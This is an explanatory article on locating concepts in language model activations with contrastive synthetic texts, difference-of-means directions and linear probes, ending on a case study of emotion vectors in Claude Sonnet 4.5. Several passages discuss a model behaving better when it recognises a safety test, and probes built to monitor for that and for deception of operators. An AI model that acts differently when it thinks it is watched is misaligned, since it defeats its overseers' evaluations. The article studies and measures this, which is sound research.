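# Finding concepts in language model activations with contrasting synthetic texts and linear probes

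## What it means to look for a concept inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate numbers, which anyone with access to the model's weights can record. Looking for a concept means searching those numbers for signs of something a person can name, such as fear, a false statement, a request that could get someone hurt, or the recognition that a conversation is a test. A concept here is any property that a person can define and that a text or situation has or lacks.

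Developers want to find concepts inside a model so they can monitor it, while researchers want to explain how it works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worried that a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay survey of the field, reports that the company built a detector for that recognition, ran it during safety tests of its Claude Mythos model, and got a positive reading between 8 and 17 percent of the time. The significance of that figure depends on what the detector picks up.

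### From text to activations

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each with two working parts. Attention moves information between tokens: it computes an update to one token's list from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. The other part, a small network that engineers call an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Both add to it, so the list after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

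$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's starting list, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the updates from attention and from the MLP in layer $k$. (The formula leaves out some rescaling that real models do.) The running total is called the residual stream, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as the channel through which all the parts of a model exchange information. This method records activations, each of which is one token's residual stream at one layer.

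Even a short text produces many activations. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, each of which produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token, so a 200-token story produces 6,400 activations, or about 26 million numbers. These activations also differ in how much of the text they can reflect. Attention at each token covers only that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can draw on the whole text, and those for a story's opening words cannot reflect a fright in its second sentence.

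### Directions, projections and probes

We can treat the 4,096 numbers of an activation as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is an arrow, also described by 4,096 numbers. The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent many concepts as directions in this space.

To measure how far an activation $h$ lies along a direction $v$, multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products, and divide by the length of $v$. The result is the projection of $h$ onto $v$:

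$$\text{proj}_v(h) = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Astral Codex Ten uses a toy model with only three numbers per activation, in which the average over many texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35). If we use that average as the cat direction, its length is $\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.87$. Suppose two new texts produce the activations (0.9, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). To project the first onto the cat direction, we multiply the matching numbers, add the products to get 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.86, and divide by the direction's length, which gives about 0.98. For the second, the sum is 0.08 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.15 and the projection is about 0.17, so only the first looks like a text about cats. Many papers also divide by the length of the activation. This gives the cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on the activation's length. The cosine similarities for these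 two texts are 0.98 and 0.19.

However, the toy direction can include numbers that are unrelated to cats. Suppose texts about everything else average (0.1, 0, 0.35). The third number is just as high in these texts as in the cat texts, so it shouldn't be part of a cat direction. Subtracting this average from the cat average leaves (0.7, 0, 0), where only the first number counts. The method therefore needs texts that lack the concept as well as texts that have it.

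A linear probe is a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant, $s = w \cdot h + b$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores separate labelled examples as well as possible. The weights form a direction at right angles to the boundary between the two classes, and the constant sets the cut-off along that direction. Different ways of fitting the probe can give different directions from the same texts.

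AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the classes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative texts score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are nine pairs to compare. The positive text scores higher in eight of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off, so a high value doesn't tell us how many false alarms a monitor would raise at a particular cut-off.

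Given a named concept, the task is to find a direction at some layer such that the projection onto it is higher where the concept is present than where it is absent, including in texts that were not used to produce the direction. Researchers often also treat the size of the projection as the degree to which the concept is present. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), for instance, assumes that an input further along the direction exhibits the concept more. Yes-or-no labels cannot test this extra assumption. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) partly tested it in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*. They assembled artificial paragraphs with varying numbers of sentences on a topic and found that the probe's average score tracked that number. This supports reading the score as a measure of how much of a text concerns the concept,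 but it doesn't show whether the score also measures how intensely the text expresses it.

### Three claims that often run together

Saying that a researcher has found the model's representation of a concept involves three claims, and each can be false while another is true. So a direction that separates the two groups of texts almost perfectly may still not be the model's representation of the concept.

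The weakest claim is that a probe can decode the concept from the activations. In a sense, the text already contains this information, and Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that no later layer can add information about the input. The network rearranges the information into a form that simple arithmetic can use, and a linear probe measures how far the rearrangement has gone. Even an untrained network does some of this. When Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training, the random layers alone reduced the error from 8 percent to 2 percent.

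Decoding can also rely on surface features of the text. Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes to tell whether sentences from company reports and news articles concern environmental, social or governance matters. Across four models and three topics, the probe beat the model's own yes-or-no answer in all twelve comparisons, and they conclude that activations contain information that the answers do not show. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled sentences while the model was only asked a question. On governance, a classifier that used only weighted counts of words and word pairs reached an accuracy of 0.856, against 0.859 to 0.863 for the probes. The gap was wider on environmental sentences, 0.883 against at least 0.943, so on that topic, at least, the probes used something beyond vocabulary.

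A stronger claim is that the direction stands for this concept and not for a correlate, something else that differs between the two groups. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) gives a clear example. Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted a direction for truth, and took each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version is true and the other false, but they differ more obviously in their last word. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" version's activation, and did the same for "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the next most prominent difference may still not be truth.

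Test texts can reveal that a probe has learned a correlate of the concept, even when the training texts do not. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied probes for replies that could lead to injury. In three of the four test sets, each user message comes with both a harmful and a harmless reply. A probe that has only learned to recognise dangerous topics gives both replies the same score, so it performs at chance. On a test set without such pairs, the same probe might look excellent. This problem is hard to rule out for the readings of test awareness in Mythos, because safety tests tend to be contrived and full of temptation, and a detector could respond to either trait instead of to test awareness.

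The remaining claim is that the model uses what the probe found. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, criticizes early work for largely assuming this. He describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Experiments that change activations directly have had mixed results. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations and found that removing an easily decoded property could do little harm to the model's performance. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust activations and improved a model's handling of subject–verb agreement, which suggests that the model relied on what that probe had found. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from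 the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed two small models through training. Some concepts stayed easy to decode while the sensitivity of the model's prediction error became less concentrated in the directions that carried them.

Even very high probe accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses a direction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) sorts experiments by what they can support. Prediction accuracy establishes a correlation. Strengthening or suppressing the direction tests for a causal effect, removing it tests whether the model needs it, and removing and then restoring it tests whether it is enough. When Anthropic suppressed test awareness in Mythos, some kinds of misbehaviour rose modestly. Astral Codex Ten objects that this result doesn't show whether the suppression removed one percent of the awareness or all of it.

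An effect on behaviour does not prove that the direction is labelled correctly. Adding a direction that mixes truth with the word "Yes" to the activations would probably make the model say "Yes" more often, but this causal effect would not show that the direction represents truth. The evidence needed depends on the purpose. Explaining why the model acted as it did requires proof that the model uses the direction, but monitoring does not, as long as the readings stay accurate on real traffic.

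### The steps

The researcher first defines the concept and what counts as its absence. A language model then writes texts that express the concept and matching texts that do not. The researcher runs both groups through the model under study, records the activations, and computes a direction that separates them. The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts one group's average activation from the other's. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Stories to Features* that contrasting one concept with different opposites can yield different directions. The researcher then tests whether projections onto the direction identify the concept in other kinds of text, including texts designed to show whether the direction tracks a correlate instead. A second test, steering, adds the direction to the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes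 as expected for that concept.

### How the method developed

The name "probe" for a linear classifier trained on a network's layers goes back to Alain and Bengio, who worked with image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image model, the probe's error fell almost without interruption from 0.94 after the first block of layers to 0.31 after the last. Others had already trained classifiers on representations of words, an idea Belinkov traces to two papers from 2015. Probing became a standard tool of computational linguistics over the next few years. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) recounts that researchers probed for parts of speech, grammatical relations between words, which noun a pronoun refers to, and world knowledge. All this work depended on labelled data, which Belinkov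 lists as a limitation because researchers could probe only for what somebody had already annotated, often only in English.

In 2022 and 2023, several groups moved from annotated datasets to pairs of prompts built to differ in one respect. Burns and colleagues found their truth direction without labels by requiring that a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts. Its accuracy averaged 71.2 percent, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. Zou and colleagues generalized the approach into three steps (design the stimuli, collect the activations, fit a linear model) and applied it to honesty, emotion, power-seeking and other concepts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023, often cited under the name Rimsky), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged activation differences over many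 multiple-choice questions, each paired with two opposite answers.

Some earlier studies had already used model-written data. Panickssery and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their questions on hallucination and refusal. Zou and colleagues derived one of their truthfulness directions from five examples written by a Llama 2 model. It scored 60.6 percent on a test of common misconceptions, slightly better than the 56.8 percent for a direction derived from fifty real exam questions. The comparison is too small to prove much about quality, but it showed that researchers didn't have to collect the texts by hand.

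By 2025, McKenzie and colleagues were using synthetic data to train monitors for high-stakes conversations. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). Six months later, Scherbakov and colleagues released two million stories covering 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, at about 48 cents per pair.

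Price is only one reason to use synthetic texts. Checkervarty observes that labelled conversations are scarce for exactly the concepts people most want to monitor. There are large annotated collections for grammar, but not for deception of an operator by an AI system, where real cases are rare, disputed and often confidential. A language model can write a thousand labelled examples on request. It can also write matching texts in which the same characters face the same situation and nobody deceives anyone, which a search through real conversations would almost never find. However, synthetic texts reflect the writing model's version of the concept, and real cases may look different. Checkervarty's probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction reached an AUROC of 0.98 when trained on conversations from the test collections themselves, but averaged 0.71 when trained on 590 synthetic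 conversations from a prompt that gave only a definition and one example.

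## What has to be true for a direction to stand for a concept

Subtracting one average activation from another always produces a direction. If a researcher split a pile of stories in two by tossing a coin, the calculation would still return thousands of numbers, and nothing about them would look wrong. For the result to stand for fear, or truth, or test awareness, five things have to be true:

1. The model represents the concept at all.
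2. It represents the concept along one direction.
3. That direction is the same across topics, formats and languages.
4. The two groups of texts differ only in the concept.
5. Reading a text about the concept produces the same representation as being in the situation.

### Whether the model represents the concept

Models represent many concepts that people can name. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found directions for sentiment, political perspective, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. Wang and colleagues found that training made concepts such as parts of speech easier for probes to read in two small models. They paired each probe with a control probe that had to learn random labels for the same words, and subtracted the control's score to remove the credit for memorising words. The remaining score usually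 rose throughout the models' training.

However, the model may represent different categories from the ones the researcher labels. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent. A researcher who had tried only the first labels might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

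It is easier to wrongly conclude that a model has a concept than to wrongly conclude that it lacks one. When a model lacks the concept, the calculation still returns a direction, but that direction stands for a correlate of the concept, such as vocabulary or subject matter.

### One direction: the formal version

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that models represent all the features they use as directions, and the weak version says that they represent some of them this way. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version but not the weak one, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to limit each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of texts, and to specify whether it is about reading the concept or about the model using it. Someone building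 a probe needs the hypothesis to hold only in that narrow form.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the hypothesis a mathematical form. They treat a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays fixed. A counterfactual pair is two outputs that differ only in the concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male–female. The model turns a context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$, its last activation before the output, and stores a vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. The probability of the next word is

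$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))$$

The concept has a linear representation if $\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})$, $\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})$ and the differences for all the other pairs point the same way. Write $\bar\gamma$ for that shared direction. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x) \cdot (\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})) = \alpha \, \lambda(x) \cdot \bar\gamma$$

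where $\alpha$ is a positive number that depends on the pair. This is the measurement result: the direction $\bar\gamma$ works as a linear probe for whether the model is about to produce the male or the female word.

Intervening on a concept requires another vector, the steering vector $\bar\lambda$. The contexts "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" differ in the odds of male and female words but not in the odds of, say, English and French ones. Subtracting the first context's activation from the second's gives $\bar\lambda$. Adding $\bar\lambda$ to an activation raises the probability of the female word without changing any concept that can vary independently of sex. In general, $\bar\lambda$ and $\bar\gamma$ point in different directions.

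How different they are, measured as an angle, depends on a choice that training does not settle. Suppose we replace every word vector $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$, for some invertible matrix $A$, and every activation $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$. All the products $\lambda \cdot \gamma$ stay the same, and so do all the model's predictions, but the angles between word vectors change. With

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

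the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, become (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Their cosine similarity has gone from 0 to 0.71 in a model that behaves exactly as before.

An inner product is the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles, and the usual rule, adding up the products of matching numbers, is only one option. Park and colleagues chose a rule that puts concepts at right angles when they can vary independently. They estimate it from the covariance of the word vectors:

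$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} v$$

Under this rule the measurement and intervention vectors coincide. The choice of inner product also matters more in some parts of the network than in others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares, can be transformed without changing any output, so the usual angles among them aren't properties of the model. The same transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so cosines there are easier to defend, but they still assume an inner product.

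In LLaMA-2 7B, Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts by comparing the vector difference between the words in each pair with the average direction from the other pairs. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, these differences aligned with the average direction much better than differences between random words did. Adding the male–female vector to the activation for "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word.

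Their evidence that independent concepts sit at right angles is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear almost everywhere, including where they should not, and even random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other in a space with thousands of dimensions. This objection doesn't apply to the alignment of the word pairs.

The theory also covers less than the method needs. It applies to the last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The theory also relies on pairs of single words. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out that no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They instead use differences between the activations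 of contrasting prompts, which is close to the method described here. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the definition to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal.

### One direction: more concepts than dimensions

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a model that can write about almost anything presumably needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is the claim that models fit them in by letting directions overlap slightly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation of a text as

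$$f = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$ in the text and $a_i$ is the vector that represents it. A probe for concept $i$ has its own vector $b_i$, and its reading is

$$b_i \cdot f = z_i (b_i \cdot a_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j (b_i \cdot a_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other concepts, which stays small if the overlaps are small and few concepts are present at once. If a text contains at most $k$ of $m$ possible concepts, Garg and colleagues prove that a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough for linear probes to read them all, and that nearly that many are necessary. The number of concepts a model can store can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number present at once takes about four times as many dimensions. A non-linear decoder needs only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, so a model could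 store concepts as directions too densely packed for linear probes to read accurately.

When the vectors for two concepts overlap, projecting an activation onto one also picks up the other. Suppose the vector for cats is (1, 0) and the vector for happiness is (0.6, 0.8). An unhappy text about a cat has the activation (1, 0), yet its projection onto the happiness vector is 0.6. The probe vector (0, 1.25) avoids this error because it gives 0 for the cat vector and 1 for the happiness vector. But it is a poor choice for steering, because adding it to an activation lowers the reading of the matching cat probe, (1, −0.75), by 0.94. Adding the happiness vector leaves the cat probe's reading unchanged. With ideal texts, the difference of means recovers $a_i$, the vector to add when steering, and a trained probe approximates $b_i$, the vector to use for measuring the concept.

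Directions for related concepts may also overlap more than they would by chance. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of words. Each list recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage, and in one case the network compressed it to 1,000 numbers. The network gave overlapping directions to words that occur together, so "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas". If language models do the same, a direction for fear will respond somewhat to danger even if the training texts have no flaws.

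*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives some support to this overall view. It proves that if activations are sums of a few directions, and the concepts occur in enough combinations, then only one efficient set of directions fits. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested a consequence with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that learn without labels to rewrite activations as a few features from a large dictionary. About 70 percent of the features recovered by dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. The two models they studied produce embeddings for whole texts, so the result may not hold for the middle layers of a chatbot.

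### One direction: the counter-evidence

Some concepts need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature that combines latitude and longitude can be reducible, because each could be a separate feature. Using sparse autoencoders, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months.

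Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly answers 31 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in that activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions throughout the plane, the model's answer changed with the angle.

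A linear probe can still pick out one day from the circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the difference between Monday's average and the average of the other days points towards Monday. Along that direction, Monday scores 1, its neighbours Tuesday and Sunday score 0.62, and the rest score below zero, so a cut-off at 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. But no single direction captures the cyclic order of all seven days. Comparing texts about days of the week in general with texts about something else would miss the circle, because the seven positions average out to its centre.

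These experiments refute the strong version of the hypothesis if "direction" means a single line. The circle can still be read linearly, as Engels and colleagues say, because it lies in a plane and two linear probes recover it. The circular shape alone would have been weaker evidence, because the compression network of Prieto and colleagues also put the months in a circle even though each month had its own direction. That circle arose because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages.

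Models often represent concepts that come in an order along curves. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found such curves in several domains where a concept varies continuously, and changed a model's behaviour by moving activations along them. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes from numerical tasks that purely linear representations are often inadequate, even where a probe can read the quantity locally. A researcher who wants to know how afraid a text sounds, and not only whether it expresses fear, therefore has reason to check intermediate degrees of fear.

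A concept may also have several directions that can each stand for it. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for sets of up to five perpendicular directions for truth in models that answered "Yes" or "No" to simple statements. They trained each direction so that adding it to the activations turned "No" into "Yes" for false statements, removing it turned "Yes" into "No" for true ones, and unrelated answers changed little. All mixtures of these directions with non-negative weights form a concept cone. In Qwen 2.5 7B, picking random directions from a five-dimensional cone and removing them from the activations flipped every correct answer. In Gemma 2 2B, the share of correct answers flipped fell from 100 percent with one direction to 27.1 percent with a five-dimensional cone.

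The cones are evidence against truth having a unique direction, but one direction may still be enough, since a single direction flipped at least 98.6 percent of answers in all five models. Some directions in a cone may also not represent truth, because a direction that merely favoured the word "Yes" would meet both training conditions on answers.

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) study softmax, the formula that turns a model's last activation into probabilities. They show that equal steps through activation space need not produce equal changes in the output, so moving in a straight line may not have the intended effect. They also criticise the common practice of steering by adding a probe's weights to the activation, because, as in the cat example, the weights are the wrong kind of vector to add. In Gemma 3 4B, adding the weights of a probe for third-person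 verbs also raised the probability of the unrelated word "to". Their alternative converts the activation into the average word vector it predicts, adds the probe's weights there and converts back. Their results limit how a direction can be used for steering, but not whether it can be used to detect a concept, since they assume that an accurate linear probe exists.

Another difficulty concerns the sum itself. If an activation is simply a sum of concepts, the sequences 2, 1, 7 and 2, 7, 1 get the same activation, and so do "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models combine each item, or filler, with a role such as subject or second position. In their scheme, every filler has a vector $f_i$, every role has a vector $r_i$, and the representation is a table of numbers

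$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

which a further linear map turns into an activation.

This also explains why linear probes work. For each role there is a vector $u$ whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with every other role's vector is 0. Multiplying $T$ by the $u$ for "subject" leaves only the subject's filler, and a second weighted sum checks whether that filler is "actor". A single linear probe can do both steps because two weighted sums in a row can be combined into one. Zhang and McCoy tested the scheme on sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. It accounted for over 60 percent of the variation in the activations of three language models and over 90 percent in three embedding models. Probes built from it performed about as well as trained ones.

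On this account, one word for a concept may correspond to several directions. This is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis if "actor as subject" and "actor as object" count as separate concepts. In this scheme, before the final linear map, the cosine similarity between the directions for one filler in two roles equals the cosine similarity between the two role vectors. If the role vectors are at right angles, a probe trained on actors as subjects won't detect actors as objects.

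### The same direction across topics, formats and languages

Some directions carry over to new kinds of text. Park and colleagues derived a French–Spanish direction from pairs of single words, and it separated random French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a truth direction, found by Marks and Tegmark, that worked across varied topics. Peng and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five collections of text and found that any two shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. The overlap was mostly zero for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

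A direction found in one set of examples may not carry over to another, even for relations that look simple. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, an early set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of analogy questions like "king is to queen" on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one. They also warn that studies may use the same name for different things. One study of gender compared words such as "king" and "queen", while another looked at stereotypes in sentences about nurses.

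There is little evidence on whether a concept has the same direction in different languages. Park and colleagues' definition requires the pairs "king"–"queen" and the French "roi"–"reine" to share a direction, but their male–female pairs came from an English word list.

A direction that separates a mixed set of texts may still fail on other kinds of text. Suppose a concept has one direction in stories and another, at right angles to it, in emails. The difference of means over an equal mix points halfway between them, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each. It may separate both kinds of text well enough but fail on a third kind, such as chat logs. Computing a direction for each kind separately and comparing them would reveal the problem, as would leaving one kind out of training and testing on it.

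### Two groups that differ only in the concept

If activations are sums of concept vectors, then the difference of means is

$$\bar f^{+} - \bar f^{-} = \sum_i (\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}) \, a_i$$

where the bars mark averages over the texts with the concept (+) and without it (−). Every concept whose average strength differs between the groups contributes to the result. Suppose fear averages 0.9 in the frightening stories and 0.1 in the others, and night-time averages 0.6 and 0.1. The direction is then 0.8 times the fear vector plus 0.5 times the night vector.

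The formula allows two matched texts to differ in ways other than the concept, as long as these differences cancel out over the whole set. Nguyen and Leng note that "king" and "queen" differ in sex, but also in their first letter and in their rank in a pack of cards. Adding many other pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "uncle" and "aunt", dilutes the effect of letter and rank. But more data doesn't remove a difference that is consistent across the set. If fear always comes at night in the stories, the direction will partly stand for night, even with a million stories.

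Trained probes have the same weakness. Park and colleagues observe that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to respond to maleness. Their definition of a steering vector avoids this by requiring pairs of prompts that leave every independent concept unchanged, but they had trouble finding such prompts and derived the vector from word pairs instead. Whether a language model can write texts that come close enough to meeting this requirement depends on how it is instructed.

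### Reading about a situation and being in it

A researcher can have a model write stories in which someone realises they are being tested, then use the resulting direction to monitor a model that is taking a test. This relies on the least tested of the five assumptions, that the model represents a situation the same way whether it is reading about the situation or is in it.

Under the role-and-filler scheme, a direction for fear learned from stories could fail to detect fear that the model expresses in its own reply. The model would combine the filler "fear" with the role of a character in the stories and with the role of the speaker in its reply, so the direction would detect the speaker's fear only as far as the two role vectors overlap. Zhang and McCoy tested positions in a sequence and grammatical roles, so their work doesn't show whether models assign emotions or beliefs to their owners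 in this way. The Othello network does show that point of view can matter, since its clearest representation of a piece was relative to the player about to move.

If the assumption fails, a monitor may flag a user's request for help with a novel about a liar, and miss a case where the model deceives the user in plain, businesslike prose. Testing the assumption requires one set of prompts that put the model in situations where the concept applies without naming it, and another set that discuss the concept at length while the model's own situation stays ordinary.

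## A complete example: emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues applies every step of the method to a commercial model. The researchers derived directions, which they call emotion vectors, from stories about fictional characters and tested them on the model's own replies, so the study is also relevant to the last of the five assumptions.

### From 171 words to 171 vectors

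The researchers paired each of 171 emotion words with the same 100 story premises, such as a neighbour's tree falling on someone's property. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote twelve one-paragraph stories for each pair, 205,200 in all. The prompt prohibited using the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one "angry" story about the fallen tree, the narrator breaks a coffee mug against the sink and looks up a lawyer. The researchers checked the output by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions.

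Both rules guard against confounds. Every emotion gets the same premises, so the premise can't be what separates "angry" from "calm". The emotion word never appears in the text, so a vector can't simply detect that word.

The researchers then ran the stories through the same model and recorded its residual stream. They averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $\bar h_e$ is the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

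$$v_e = \bar h_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar h_{e'}$$

The comparison texts are therefore stories about other emotions, not neutral texts. Anything all the stories share cancels out, including the fact that they are emotional.

These vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers added a cleaning step. They generated emotionless dialogues in which a person asks an assistant for help, and ran principal component analysis on the resulting activations. They kept enough of the leading directions to cover 50 percent of the variance, and removed them from each vector:

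$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_j \cdot v_e)\, u_j$$

Here $u_1$ to $u_k$ are the neutral directions, each of length 1. If neutral texts varied mostly along (1, 0, 0), for example, the vector (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) would become (0, 0.7, 0.1). Removing these directions made the readings less erratic from token to token, but the main findings also held without it. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

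As a sanity check, the researchers looked at how the 171 vectors differ from one another. The main axis of variation ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that had human ratings, this axis correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second axis correlated at 0.66 with arousal (how activated a person is). The researchers don't find this surprising, and expect that a much simpler representation of the same words would show something similar.

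### What the vectors respond to

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over large collections of documents and chat logs, and found that the passages with the highest readings illustrated the right emotions. They showed excerpts but gave no error rate. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, checked this more closely on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with no chat training, using 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top passages fit the emotion, but the token with the highest reading often didn't. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. The emotion's own word appeared in 148 of the top documents but had the highest reading in only nine of them. The vectors are therefore better evidence about a passage than about any one token in it.

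Another test used twelve user messages that suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone who has been out of work for 18 months and just received an eviction notice. Sofroniew and colleagues took the reading at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply, and the expected vector was generally active. The "loving" vector rose for all twelve messages. The researchers connect this with the model's tendency to reply with empathy, which suggests that readings at this point partly reflect the coming reply. When Hollowell tried a version of this test on Gemma, the right emotion didn't have the highest reading in any of the twelve cases. Correcting for each vector's usual level gave a much better result, but Hollowell chose that correction after the test had failed and doesn't count it as a finding. Hollowell also took the reading at the end of the user's message,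 which was a weaker position in the original study.

The painkiller test is harder to explain by vocabulary. The user writes "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the number changes. Sofroniew and colleagues report that as the dose becomes dangerous, the "afraid" reading rises and the "calm" reading falls. In another version, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more. Increasing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg still raised the "terrified" reading in later layers, so the "terrified" vector responds to what the dose means and not to the user's mood. It is still unclear whether the vector represents fear or danger.

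### Preferences and behaviour

To see whether the vectors relate to the model's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between two at a time, in all 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Across the activities, the score correlated at 0.71 with the reading for "blissful" and at −0.74 with that for "hostile".

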